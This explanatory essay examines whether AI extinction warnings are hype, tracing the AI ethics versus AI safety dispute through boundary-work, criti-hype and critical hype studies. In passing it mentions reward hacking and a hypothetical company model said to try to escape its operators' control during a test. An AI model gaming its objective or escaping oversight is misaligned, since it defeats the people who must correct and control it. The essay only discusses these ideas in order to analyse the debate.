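# Are AI risk warnings hype? The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

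## The two research communities and what the hype charge claims

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research on the harms of artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Researchers in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI, including misuse, loss of human control and human extinction. Since 2023, many ethics scholars have called warnings of AI catastrophe hype, arguing that they serve as advertising for AI and the firms that build it. Safety researchers reject the accusation.

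Outsiders tend to find the hostility odd, since both groups want AI to do less damage. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety. Aaronson admitted that until a few months earlier he had thought AI ethics and AI safety meant more or less the same thing, but said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks the remark is exaggerated but closer to the truth than one might wish.

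### Origins

Both fields became organised areas of research from the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces them back to technology ethics, safety engineering, and science and technology studies (the study of how science and society shape each other).

AI ethics grew out of computing ethics, robot ethics and machine ethics. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter on the donors and organisations behind AI safety, Campos and Schiff attribute the field's growth up to 2020 to worry about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and algorithmic bias. Scholars in the field come from philosophy, sociology, history, information science and several other disciplines, and many sum up their concerns as fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Governments took notice early, and official AI strategies very commonly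 contain long sections on ethics.

The fear behind AI safety predates the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines might come to dominate their makers as they grew more capable. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to take up the problem, but his original aim was to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes humans at any cognitive task. Campos and Schiff say the institute turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff concluded that AGI could wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought these ideas to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

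Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by machine-learning researchers, turned this general worry into five engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend.

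People who feared AGI and people who wanted to build it knew each other from early on. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, who was then the institute's main donor and became DeepMind's first investor. People who suspect that the warnings serve the industry can cite this history, but the introduction is not evidence that either party doubted the danger.

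In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the safety community produces and spreads knowledge. They describe it as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of establishing what is true, and they examined four of its activities: career advising and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members have since moved into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. According to the abstract of a talk by Ahmed at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, this ensures them a continuing say in the global debate about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on the same study to describe close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with outsized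 influence on policy.

Work of this kind can explain how a belief spreads through a community but cannot settle whether it is true. It also covers only one side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that an equivalent analysis of AI ethics is largely lacking.

### Questions, evidence and money

If a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men, a safety researcher would probably look for a badly specified objective. The designers wanted good employees, but the program learned to find people who resemble past employees. An ethics scholar would ask why past employees were mostly men, who decided to automate the choice, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write more generally that safety researchers treat aligning AI with human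 values as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety and found that the two fields cover different topics. Ethics papers focus on the use of algorithms to manage workers, data collection without consent, and the lack of recourse against automated decisions. Safety papers deal with attackers who tamper with an agent's reward signal, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning does not match what they compute.

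The two fields differ more deeply in their standards of evidence than in their topics. Ethics scholars typically cite harms that have already happened, which an audit of a deployed system or testimony from the people it affected can document. Safety researchers are trying to anticipate events that have not occurred, so they rely on forecasts, theoretical arguments about how a very capable agent would behave, and laboratory tests in which they try to provoke dangerous behaviour from current models. Campos and Schiff concede that this is a weakness, because some of the feared outcomes may only appear in the future, leaving researchers with little feedback on whether their strategies work. A reader who trusts only documented harm will find many safety warnings speculative, whoever makes them.

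Ethics researchers publish mainly at two peer-reviewed conferences, both dating from 2018: the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference entirely their own. They often publish new work as preprints, on company blogs, or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. They usually justify this by the need for speed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. But outsiders scrutinise work published this way less, which makes a charge of exaggeration harder to dispel.

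AI companies do a growing share of safety research. Much of the money for the rest comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct effort where it does the most good. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI, according to Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. No comparable figure exists for AI ethics, whose researchers work in universities, non-profits and companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how far particular sources of funding encourage the two fields to fight.

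### Contested labels and a short chronology

Neither "AI safety" nor "AI ethics" is a neutral name. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that reserving "safety" for extinction risks implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it misjudges. "Ethics" is also misleading, because concern for future generations is itself an ethical position. Safety researchers use "existential" to refer to the end of humanity, while ethics scholars also use it for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Häggström wants to drop the older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", because many experts expect the decisive developments within years, and discrimination is not going to stop soon either.

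Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it is a mistake to separate AI safety from AI ethics. If AI safety is the attempt to prevent or reduce harm from AI, as many of its practitioners would agree, then it includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They show that many safety organisations nevertheless define the field in terms of future catastrophe and treat other harms as marginal. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats the two names as convenient labels for camps whose concerns partly overlap, and calls it simplistic to explain the split by money and competition alone.

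Some researchers belong to both camps. Roytburg and Miller looked at conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 51 percent of authors with two or more papers had work touching both fields. The measure is generous, because a paper counted as mixed if it contained just one keyword from each field's list. Most papers in either field still contain little about the other, but the finding does show that the two communities are not completely separate.

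The dispute predates ChatGPT. In January 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI. The dispute reached the general public in the spring of 2023 with two open letters, one in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and a second about the risk of extinction. That June, *Nature* published an editorial urging readers to stop talking about doomsday. In October 2023 and February 2024 *Politico* reported on the billionaires backing AI policy advisers and lobbyists in Washington. By 2025 some researchers had set up a joint body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and others were measuring the divide between the two communities. The most recent exchanges concern the warnings of autumn 2026.

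### What makes a statement hype

Hype promotes a technology by exaggerating what it can or will do. The philosopher Kristen Intemann defines it more precisely in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2020). Intemann takes the goals of science communication to be accuracy, intelligibility, help in predicting what will happen, interest in science, and trust. On this account, hype occurs when a communicator inflates the benefits of some science, or the evidence for them, and so sacrifices the goals that matter most to the audience for the sake of enthusiasm.

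Hype does not require a false statement. One of Intemann's examples is the press coverage of a stem-cell trial with eighteen stroke patients. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether the treatment was safe, but the reports focused on a 71-year-old patient who could walk again. Even if every detail were correct, readers would come away with a false idea of the evidence. Hype also does not require intent, which distinguishes it from fraud.

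Intemann uses another word, alarmism, for exaggerated danger, so critics who call an inflated warning of extinction hype are, strictly, using the wrong term. Their usage still makes sense, because a claim that an AI system could overpower humanity presents the system as extraordinarily capable as well as dangerous. An investor may care mostly about the capability, so a warning that is alarmism to other listeners can be hype to the investor.

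Anyone who calls a statement hype also makes two value judgements, about which goals of communication matter most for the audience and how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of being wrong. Intemann illustrates the second with the biologist Patricia Hunt, who found in 1998 that bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, had leached from cages and damaged the eggs of laboratory mice. Hunt warned the public while the evidence for harm to humans was still limited. Industry representatives called this alarmist, but Hunt, thinking of baby bottles, preferred to risk a false alarm rather than widespread harm to children.

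Two people can agree on everything that current AI models do and still disagree on whether a warning is hype, if one fears that warnings of a real catastrophe will be ignored and the other fears years of misdirected regulation. Data alone therefore won't settle the whole dispute.

### Five claims inside one charge

The hype charge is the accusation that warnings about AI risk promote AI or the firms that build it. It combines claims that need to be treated separately. Bristow and colleagues say talk of extinction can benefit companies by making their products look powerful, attracting recruits and investors, helping to shape regulation, and drawing attention away from copyright and surveillance. They add that well-meaning academics and campaigners can serve corporate interests unintentionally. Häggström cites other critics who say people raise safety concerns on purpose to distract from real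 issues, and dismisses this as conspiracy theory.

The hype charge contains five claims, and an invented case shows that each can be true when the others are false. In this case, a researcher at a company named Corvane announces that the company's next model could escape its operators' control. Except where noted in the table, the researcher believes the warning, the warning is accurate, and nobody outside the company reacts.

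| Claim | What it asserts | A case in which it alone is true |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | The warnings overstate what AI can do or is likely to do | The researcher has misread a test, and the model is far too weak to escape |
| Motive | Those who warn do so for gain and not from belief | The researcher thinks the danger is nonsense and hopes for a bonus, but the danger is real |
| Promotion | The warnings raise demand, investment or prestige, whatever the speaker intends | Investors infer that the model must be powerful, and Corvane's share price rises |
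| Distraction | The warnings take attention, money or policy effort from present harms | A foundation moves a grant from biased hiring software to runaway models |
| Capture | The warnings help leading firms obtain rules that favour them | Legislators require a licence that only Corvane and its largest rivals can afford |

A rising share price therefore does not show that a warning is false, and a speaker's sincerity does not by itself answer the claims about promotion, distraction and capture. Hype in Intemann's sense requires exaggeration but not a bad motive, so showing only that a warning helped sales does not show that it was hype. In practice the claims are somewhat connected, because people with something to gain are more likely to exaggerate. A listener who cannot check a warning has good reason to ask who profits from it, but that reason weakens once the argument and the test results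 are public.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Whether the warnings are exaggerated depends on how present systems perform in tests, how accurate earlier forecasts were, and whether the arguments about future systems hold. Häggström separates three premises to examine individually: that machines could far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take over the world, that people could build such machines fairly soon, and that the machines may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of exaggeration, because someone who gives a disaster a one-in-ten chance also expects it not to happen.

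Motive is the hardest part of the hype charge to establish. Useful evidence would include what a speaker said before having any stake in the industry, what they say in private, and what they have given up to speak. Each person's motives have to be examined separately, because chief executives, salaried researchers and professors without shares all issue warnings, and their incentives differ.

The other three claims are about the effects of warnings, so they don't depend on what the speakers intend. They are difficult to test because it is hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. The promotion claim could be tested by studying how investors, customers and job applicants respond to warnings, ideally in experiments that show a warning to only some of them. This claim is also the closest to what Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it.

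Whether interest in one field distracts from another depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Häggström observes that a surge of interest in one field may reduce interest in a neighbouring field or increase interest in both, and that only data can show which happens. Counting how often journalists mention risks is too crude a method, as Intemann argues about press coverage of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. In one study, 61 percent of the articles discussed risks or uncertainties, but many of them focused on designer babies, a remote prospect, which could leave readers unaware of more pressing problems such as unintended edits.

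Evidence of regulatory capture can come from lobbying records, successive drafts of bills and estimates of who would bear the cost of compliance. These can show whether a company asked for a rule and whether the rule would hurt its smaller competitors more. Linking the rule to the warnings would also require evidence that legislators acted because of them.

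## Boundary-work and criti-hype: two theories of the dispute

Two ideas from the social study of science and technology help explain what people are doing when they call a warning hype. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn described boundary-work, the arguments scientists use to separate real science, and its authority, from what they exclude. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Gieryn wrote about Victorian physicists and phrenologists, and Vinsel about technology critics in general, so neither set out to explain a dispute among AI researchers.

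### Gieryn's theory of boundary-work

Philosophers and sociologists had long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if data could refute it. Robert Merton pointed to the norms of scientific communities, such as organised skepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars thought the search had failed, because each proposed feature was also found outside science or was missing from much of what scientists do. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that people still draw the line every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. Gieryn therefore asked how scientists get the public to accept their account of science, rather than what science is.

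Gieryn defines boundary-work as attributing "selected characteristics" to science (to its practitioners, methods, knowledge, values or organisation) in order to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. Scientists can say many true things about their work, and when they face a rival, they choose the ones that make the rival look bad.

The physicist John Tyndall did this kind of boundary-work against two rivals at once, the churches and the engineers. He gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in London and campaigned for public money for science when British scientists had few paid posts. The churches stood in the way because they controlled much of education and claimed authority over natural events. In 1872, after national prayers for the Prince of Wales's recovery from typhoid, Tyndall backed an experiment in which the country would pray for the patients of one hospital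 and doctors would compare death rates before and after. Nobody carried it out. Engineers were an obstacle because their steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to scientific research, which weakened the case for funding it.

Tyndall described science as useful, empirical, skeptical and free of emotion when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and pure when he contrasted it with engineering. He argued that brewers knew from experience how to make beer but could not explain why a batch went sour, and that inventors wanted money while scientists wanted truth. He treated usefulness as a virtue of science when arguing against the church, but against the engineers he compared science to the *Iliad*, which nobody expects to have practical uses.

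Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of lying. Science is both practical and theoretical, so its spokesmen can honestly describe it in more than one way, and their interests guide which description they use. The campaign seems to have worked, although Gieryn is careful about cause and effect. By 1914 British public spending on civil research had reached two million pounds, 3.6 percent of all civil expenditure.

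In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists and anatomists were rivals who both claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, and that bumps on the skull reveal each organ's size. Their leading Scottish advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies said that religious and political ambitions had corrupted phrenologists' judgement, that the theory was too vague to test, and that Combe appealed to popular opinion because no practising anatomist would vouch for the theory.

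The philosopher William Hamilton tried to test phrenology. Combe taught that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. Hamilton's experiments indicated the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, so exact measurements were irrelevant. Combe also refused to accept the experts as judges, since most had already expressed their contempt, and invited audiences to examine nature for themselves. He pointed out that established experts had denied Galileo's truths too. The anatomists won the dispute. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas but excluded the phrenologists.

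Gieryn's last case was a then-current dispute over whether the Soviet military was benefiting from openly published American research, as the Reagan administration feared. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an engineering conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded by sharply distinguishing science from technology. It argued that universities produce basic knowledge, which is of little direct use to an enemy, and that the damaging leaks came from equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. The panel played down that distinction when it asked for more research funding, arguing that American technology and military strength depend on basic science.

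Gieryn drew three aims of boundary-work from these cases. Tyndall wanted to expand science's authority into territory that clergy and engineers held. The anatomists wanted to keep professional authority for themselves, and excluded rivals with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur". The Academy's panel wanted to protect scientists' autonomy by blaming outsiders for harmful uses of scientific work. Gieryn expected to find the same style in quarrels between disciplines and specialties within science, so applying the theory to AI ethics and AI safety is only a small extension. A later book on the theory, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, has chapters on how the US Congress separated natural from social science and on cold fusion, a scientific quarrel that also drew in the mass media and politicians.

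AI research itself may have begun with boundary-work. According to *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, the mathematician John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 workshop because he wanted one that would suit several research communities and keep out Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Wiener's warning about machines dominating their makers came in 1960.

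### Two sentences from the dispute

Bender and Hanna are also among the best-known scholars to call extinction warnings hype. In their early 2024 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they wrote that corporate labs justify their posturing about catastrophe with "pseudoscientific research reports that misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

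They don't count the laboratories' reports as science. Their examples are OpenAI's technical reports on GPT-4, then its newest model, and a 155-page preprint in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find signs of general intelligence in the model. Elsewhere in the article, they extend this exclusion to academic groups that get a disproportionate share of their money from industry. They are suspicious of people who warn of doom because those people cite this work.

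Bender and Hanna object that other researchers cannot reproduce the results, that companies hide behind trade secrecy, and that the tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. They also consider the scenarios imaginary, unlike wrongful arrests or wage theft. They contrast this work with that of scholars "who practice peer review". That contrast works well against safety researchers, who publish much of their work on company blogs and web forums. It would work less well against an industry laboratory that published in refereed journals. Bender and Hanna do not object to theory as such, since they include "theory building" in their own description of solid work.

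The sentence mentions what is at stake, the attention of regulators, and the article ends by urging policymakers to rely on scholarship about existing harms. All of this closely resembles what the Edinburgh anatomists did. They too used the prefix "pseudo", complained about untestable claims and appealed to qualified judges.

On the other side of the dispute is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He had just left Google to warn about AI when he appeared on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* on 2 May 2023. He said that the concerns of earlier critics of Google, such as the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

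At stake here is the standing of people who warn about AI, not their status as scientists. Hinton excludes the ethics researchers' concerns from the most alarming dangers because an AI takeover would affect everyone. That ranking also depends on how likely a takeover is. The next day Hinton wrote on Twitter that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, but "without much confidence". Gebru and a colleague, Margaret Mitchell, had already had their own conflicts with Google over its AI research, and Hinton was now telling a television audience that his more recent departure concerned something graver. Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off", meaning the harms to people whom the technology industry marginalises.

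Gieryn's theory fits Hinton less neatly than it fits Bender and Hanna. Of the three aims, expansion of authority comes closest, because Hinton used his standing as an expert on how neural networks learn to rank harms to society, a subject on which Gebru and Mitchell had a strong claim to expertise. But ranking a rival's concerns lower is milder than calling the rival's research fake. Both sides have been harsher. Bristow and colleagues' guide to the two camps records ethics scholars calling safety concerns pseudo-religious and a fetish, and safety advocates dismissing ethics concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues". The charge of pseudo-religion resembles Tyndall's case against the clergy, and the charge of political bias resembles the anatomists' complaint about phrenologists with a political mission. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their sources to protect the people involved,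 so readers cannot check every example.

This kind of reading cannot show who is right. The Edinburgh anatomists had careers and reputations to protect, and they were also correct that the bumps on a skull do not reveal a person's character. If Combe had been correct instead, Gieryn could have told the same story about the anatomists' interests. Bender and Hanna complain that outsiders cannot test OpenAI's claims because the company will not describe its training data. Ethics scholars benefit from making this complaint, but whether it is fair depends only on OpenAI's conduct. Similarly, whether Hinton's remark is right depends on the probability of a takeover.

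The theory is also rather easy to apply, since almost any criticism of a rival's methods can look like boundary-work to someone looking for it, even criticism that every competent researcher would share. Gieryn could support his reading of the Edinburgh dispute by pointing to its consequences, such as Combe's failure to get the chair. In the AI dispute, a sentence in a magazine or on television shows only an attempt to shift attention.

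### New York and the "hype-beasts"

People who build and finance AI also accuse one another of hype. For *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026), researchers interviewed 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors who work on AI in New York. The interviewees distinguished their work from that of "hype-beasts" in San Francisco, but they drew on the same expectations about AI's power to transform society and made money from them.

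The researchers call this symbolic boundary work and describe how it helps New Yorkers. It makes the local industry look legitimate, gives investors and founders a moral vocabulary for deciding whose company deserves capital, and lets them feel urgency about their work on a different timescale from San Francisco's. It also places the blame for an industry-wide habit on people in a distant place. Of Gieryn's three aims, this shifting of blame is closest to the protection of autonomy.

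Interviews like these are good evidence of how people want to be seen, but weaker evidence on whether New York companies exaggerate less, though they may. The study does establish that someone can denounce hype while making a living from it. This does not apply directly to ethics scholars, since few of them sell AI. But scholars can benefit from public excitement about a technology through grants, invitations and readers, which is what bothered Vinsel.

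### Vinsel's criti-hype

Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. Vinsel first applied it to, among others, Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* describes companies that predict and steer people's behaviour, and *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former technology employees warn that social media manipulates its users. Vinsel shared these critics' dislike of the companies but objected that such critics believed too much of what the companies said about themselves.

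Belshaw's blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, whose title is Vinsel's own comment on the word, quotes the essay at length. According to Vinsel, promoters of technologies such as AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering and cryptocurrencies promise that these will soon transform society. The critics Vinsel describes also predict extraordinary change, but replace the benefits with dangers. They "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes".

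Belshaw's example comes from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Meta, Zuckerberg's company, tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at getting people to buy things. A critic who accepts this might warn that Meta can control minds. The critic and the company disagree about whether this power is good, but both accept that it exists without having checked. Criti-hype like this also adds to the hype it draws on, because an advertiser who hears the warning gets a kind of testimonial from someone with no reason to flatter Meta.

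Much of the essay is about academics. Vinsel says that since at least the 1990s, public and private funders have given university researchers large grants to study the social and moral aspects of one "emerging" technology after another, and that many of these researchers repeated or exaggerated the promoters' most dramatic predictions. He calls the worst of them "professional concern trolls of technoculture". Belshaw, who saw the same pattern in online education, adds that algorithms promote whatever looks amazing or terrible, so measured reports get little attention.

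These accounts give good reasons why a critic might repeat a company's claims. They do not show that the repetition raises sales or investment.

Vinsel's "criti-hype" resembles the "wishful worry", a phrase that Bristow and colleagues trace to a 2019 essay by the historian David C. Brock about the people who moderate content for internet companies. Brock defined wishful worries as "problems that it would be nice to have", and contrasted them with the agonies of the present. One example is worrying about how people will fill their days once machines do all the work, which assumes that the machines will succeed. Brock's phrase is mainly about priorities, whereas criti-hype is about the effect on a technology's reputation. Neither term fits human extinction perfectly. Nobody would find extinction nice to have, so a critic who calls it a wishful worry must mean that a machine powerful enough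 to cause it would be nice to have.

### How the word changed its target

In Vinsel's essay, companies make boasts and other people turn them into warnings. With AI, these two roles began to merge, because company leaders issued warnings themselves. Vice's introduction to a podcast interview with Vinsel shows the meaning of "criti-hype" beginning to shift too. The introduction describes criti-hype as a kind of "techno doomerism", gives the example of an artificial general intelligence that fires nuclear weapons or turns people into paperclips, and adds that people tell you this "when they're selling something".

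By 2024 "criti-hype" was familiar enough for Bristow and colleagues to list it among the pejoratives that safety researchers complain about. Their source for the word is a criticism of the March 2023 pause letter, which a non-profit organised, not an AI company. The word still applied to outside critics as well as to companies selling AI.

In October 2026 the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones applied the term criti-hype only to sellers of technology. His *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, describes it as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of technology. Jones was responding to warnings of extinction from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and from one who still led a team there. In his version, journalists gullibly repeat the sellers' claims, as critics did in the 2021 version. Other critics make the same accusation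 without using the term. In a May 2026 BBC article, Bender called companies' alarms about their own products "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab summarises the article in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The newer meaning is a more serious accusation because it involves motive. The critics Vinsel described were credulous, and perhaps careerist, but they believed their own warnings, whereas Jones calls the companies' predictions self-promotion. Showing criti-hype in the 2021 sense requires finding a false claim of capability and a critic who repeated it, and the 2026 sense also requires evidence of what the company was trying to do. A professor who owns no shares and fears extinction could be guilty of the first but hardly of the second, so a writer who switches between the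 two meanings can make a charge of gullibility sound like proof of fraud.

In the same article, Jones calls the existential threat "very real" and mentions rogue AI that builds biological weapons or attacks critical infrastructure. Jones objects that constant exaggeration leaves people unable to tell which warnings to take seriously. Some safety researchers could accept much of that argument.

Ethics scholars are open to the charge of criti-hype too, and Vinsel has made it against similar scholars. In an essay of April 2024, he complained about progressive academics who denounce the harms of technology and then study products that hardly exist. Neil Selwyn, who researches education and technology at Monash University, summarises the argument in *Start Where the Pain Is*, which NEPC, a US education policy centre, republished. Announcements of new products tempt researchers because novelty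 brings citations, book contracts and grants. Selwyn admits that he feels this temptation too. Researchers can end up criticising software that reads pupils' emotions, or headbands that measure their brain activity, without checking whether schools use them, and hardly any do. Selwyn thinks that many education technology firms aim mainly to develop the idea of a product to attract investment, and that sustained criticism helps to keep the idea alive.

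Not all research on present harms is vulnerable in this way. Suppose a company sells software that it says detects dishonesty in a job applicant's face. A scholar who warns that employers will soon see into applicants' minds has accepted the sales pitch, while one who shows that the software rejects honest people at random has contradicted it. Bender and Hanna's writing about wrongful arrests is the second kind of criticism, because a face recognition system that names the wrong suspect does harm by failing. A useful test for criti-hype is therefore whether the harm requires the product to work as advertised. Most extinction scenarios require AI to become extremely capable, so safety researchers face the charge more often. Bender is less open to it than most scholars, having rejected the capability claims outright, and Vinsel has interviewed Bender sympathetically in a conversation that appeared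 as New Books Network's *Emily M. Bender on AI Hype*.

Vinsel proposes starting with problems that already hurt people, such as poor housing, unsafe water or insecure work, and only then asking what part technology plays. Selwyn repeats Vinsel's example of the sociologist Julia Ticona, who recruited precarious workers in phone shops and petrol stations and learned how mobile phones fitted into their working lives. This is a good way to find neglected harms, but it cannot reveal harms that have no victims yet. Selwyn grants that there may be value in watching for new threats, but doubts that scholars' takedowns are what keeps bad products out of schools. Waiting until people are hurt would be a poor way to handle a danger that might be irreversible the first time it occurs, and the two sides disagree about whether AI poses such a danger.

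Calling a warning criti-hype also presupposes that the capability claims behind it are false. If a company announces that its model can break into computer networks and the model really can, a critic who repeats this and warns about it is passing on accurate information. Anyone who uses the term therefore needs separate evidence that the warning exaggerates. Vinsel's list of hyped technologies runs from genetic engineering to blockchain, and some of these have delivered far more than others. The answer can also change over time, since a warning that was far-fetched about the AI of 2021 may be reasonable about later systems.

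### Critical hype studies

Some scholars no longer treat hype as a question of whether claims are true or false. When *Politico* asked Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, which technology was the most overhyped of 2023, Whittaker declined to pick one and said that "the venture capital business model needs to be understood as requiring hype", as Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) recounts. Investors fund companies years before there are profits to examine, so founders have to win them over with promises about the future. On this view, debunking individual products doesn't address why the exaggerated claims keep coming.

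A research field has formed around this idea. By the spring of 2025, scholars of science and technology were meeting to discuss what *Will the bubble burst?* (Michalec, 2025) calls "hype machines". A panel at the STS Italia (2025) conference invited studies of abandoned hypes, of technologies that progressed without hype, and of "responsible hype", which people use for socially beneficial ends. In February 2026, 21 researchers formally announced the field. *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) argues that hype is a condition that structures innovation, "not mere exaggeration or distortion", because it influences which futures people consider possible and which of them get funding. The researchers' methods range from ethnography to computational analysis and art, and they want schools and universities to teach "hype literacy".

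One of the group, the political scientist Jascha Bareis, applied the approach to chatbots in *Ask Me Anything* (2026), which examines company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent figures in Silicon Valley, and articles in the *New York Times*. Bareis concludes that privileged "hypers" and a media frenzy together drove the excitement about ChatGPT, that the public and politicians helped to carry it, and that companies alone could not have produced it. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, also study hype through what it does. In their account, it organises attention, resources and meaning in and around newsrooms.

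Members of the field disagree about how deliberate hype is. The STS Italia panel was willing to treat it as a motivating force that might do some good. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* presents it as a deliberate political project that often benefits elites. It cites the internet bubble, when annual venture capital investment rose from $1.5 billion in 1994 to $90 billion in 2000. That rise shows how much money a promise can attract, but not that the people making the promise disbelieved it. The internet did change commerce and the media, though many of the investors lost their money.

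This approach avoids the weakness of criti-hype, since a researcher can trace how a warning attracts money without first deciding whether the warning is true. But it also means that calling a warning hype no longer implies that anything is wrong with it. If any vision of the future that attracts funds and attention counts as hype, then an accurate warning about a dangerous technology can be hype, and so can a campaign for cleaner energy.

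*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on the AI research community, has a stricter definition that is more helpful for judging warnings. It defines AI hype as any claim about performance, or story about capabilities, that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means properly designed, reproducible research whose results hold beyond the original experiment. A company's report that its model tried to escape during a test would count as hype if outsiders could not repeat the test. So would an estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction with no published reasoning behind it. A careful theoretical argument that very capable systems will resist control might not count as hype, even though no such system has yet taken over anything. The definition also applies to skeptics. Bender and Hanna's statement that language models cannot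 reason is also a claim about capability, and it needs the same kind of support.

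## The ethics scholars' case against extinction warnings

Ethics scholars who reject extinction warnings argue that talk of machines with minds of their own obscures human responsibility. When an AI system hurts somebody, a court or a regulator can hold accountable the people who built it, sold it and decided to rely on it.

The ethics scholars have in mind cases like the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit in 2023. Face recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect in a robbery and carjacking, and police held her for 11 hours while she was eight months pregnant, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). The software was wrong, but a company supplied it and officers acted on its output. Researchers had warned about this kind of error for years. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph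 and found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 percent for white men.

The scholars also dispute what language models can do. The models write fluently, so readers easily imagine somebody behind the words. In their Scientific American article, Bender and Hanna compare a chatbot to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives a stock answer to any question, because the user supplies all the meaning. If they are right, a scientist who warns that such a system might outwit humanity is crediting a company's product with an ability it lacks. In her testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), Bender avoided calling the technologies artificial intelligence and described them instead as "being marketed as" artificial intelligence.

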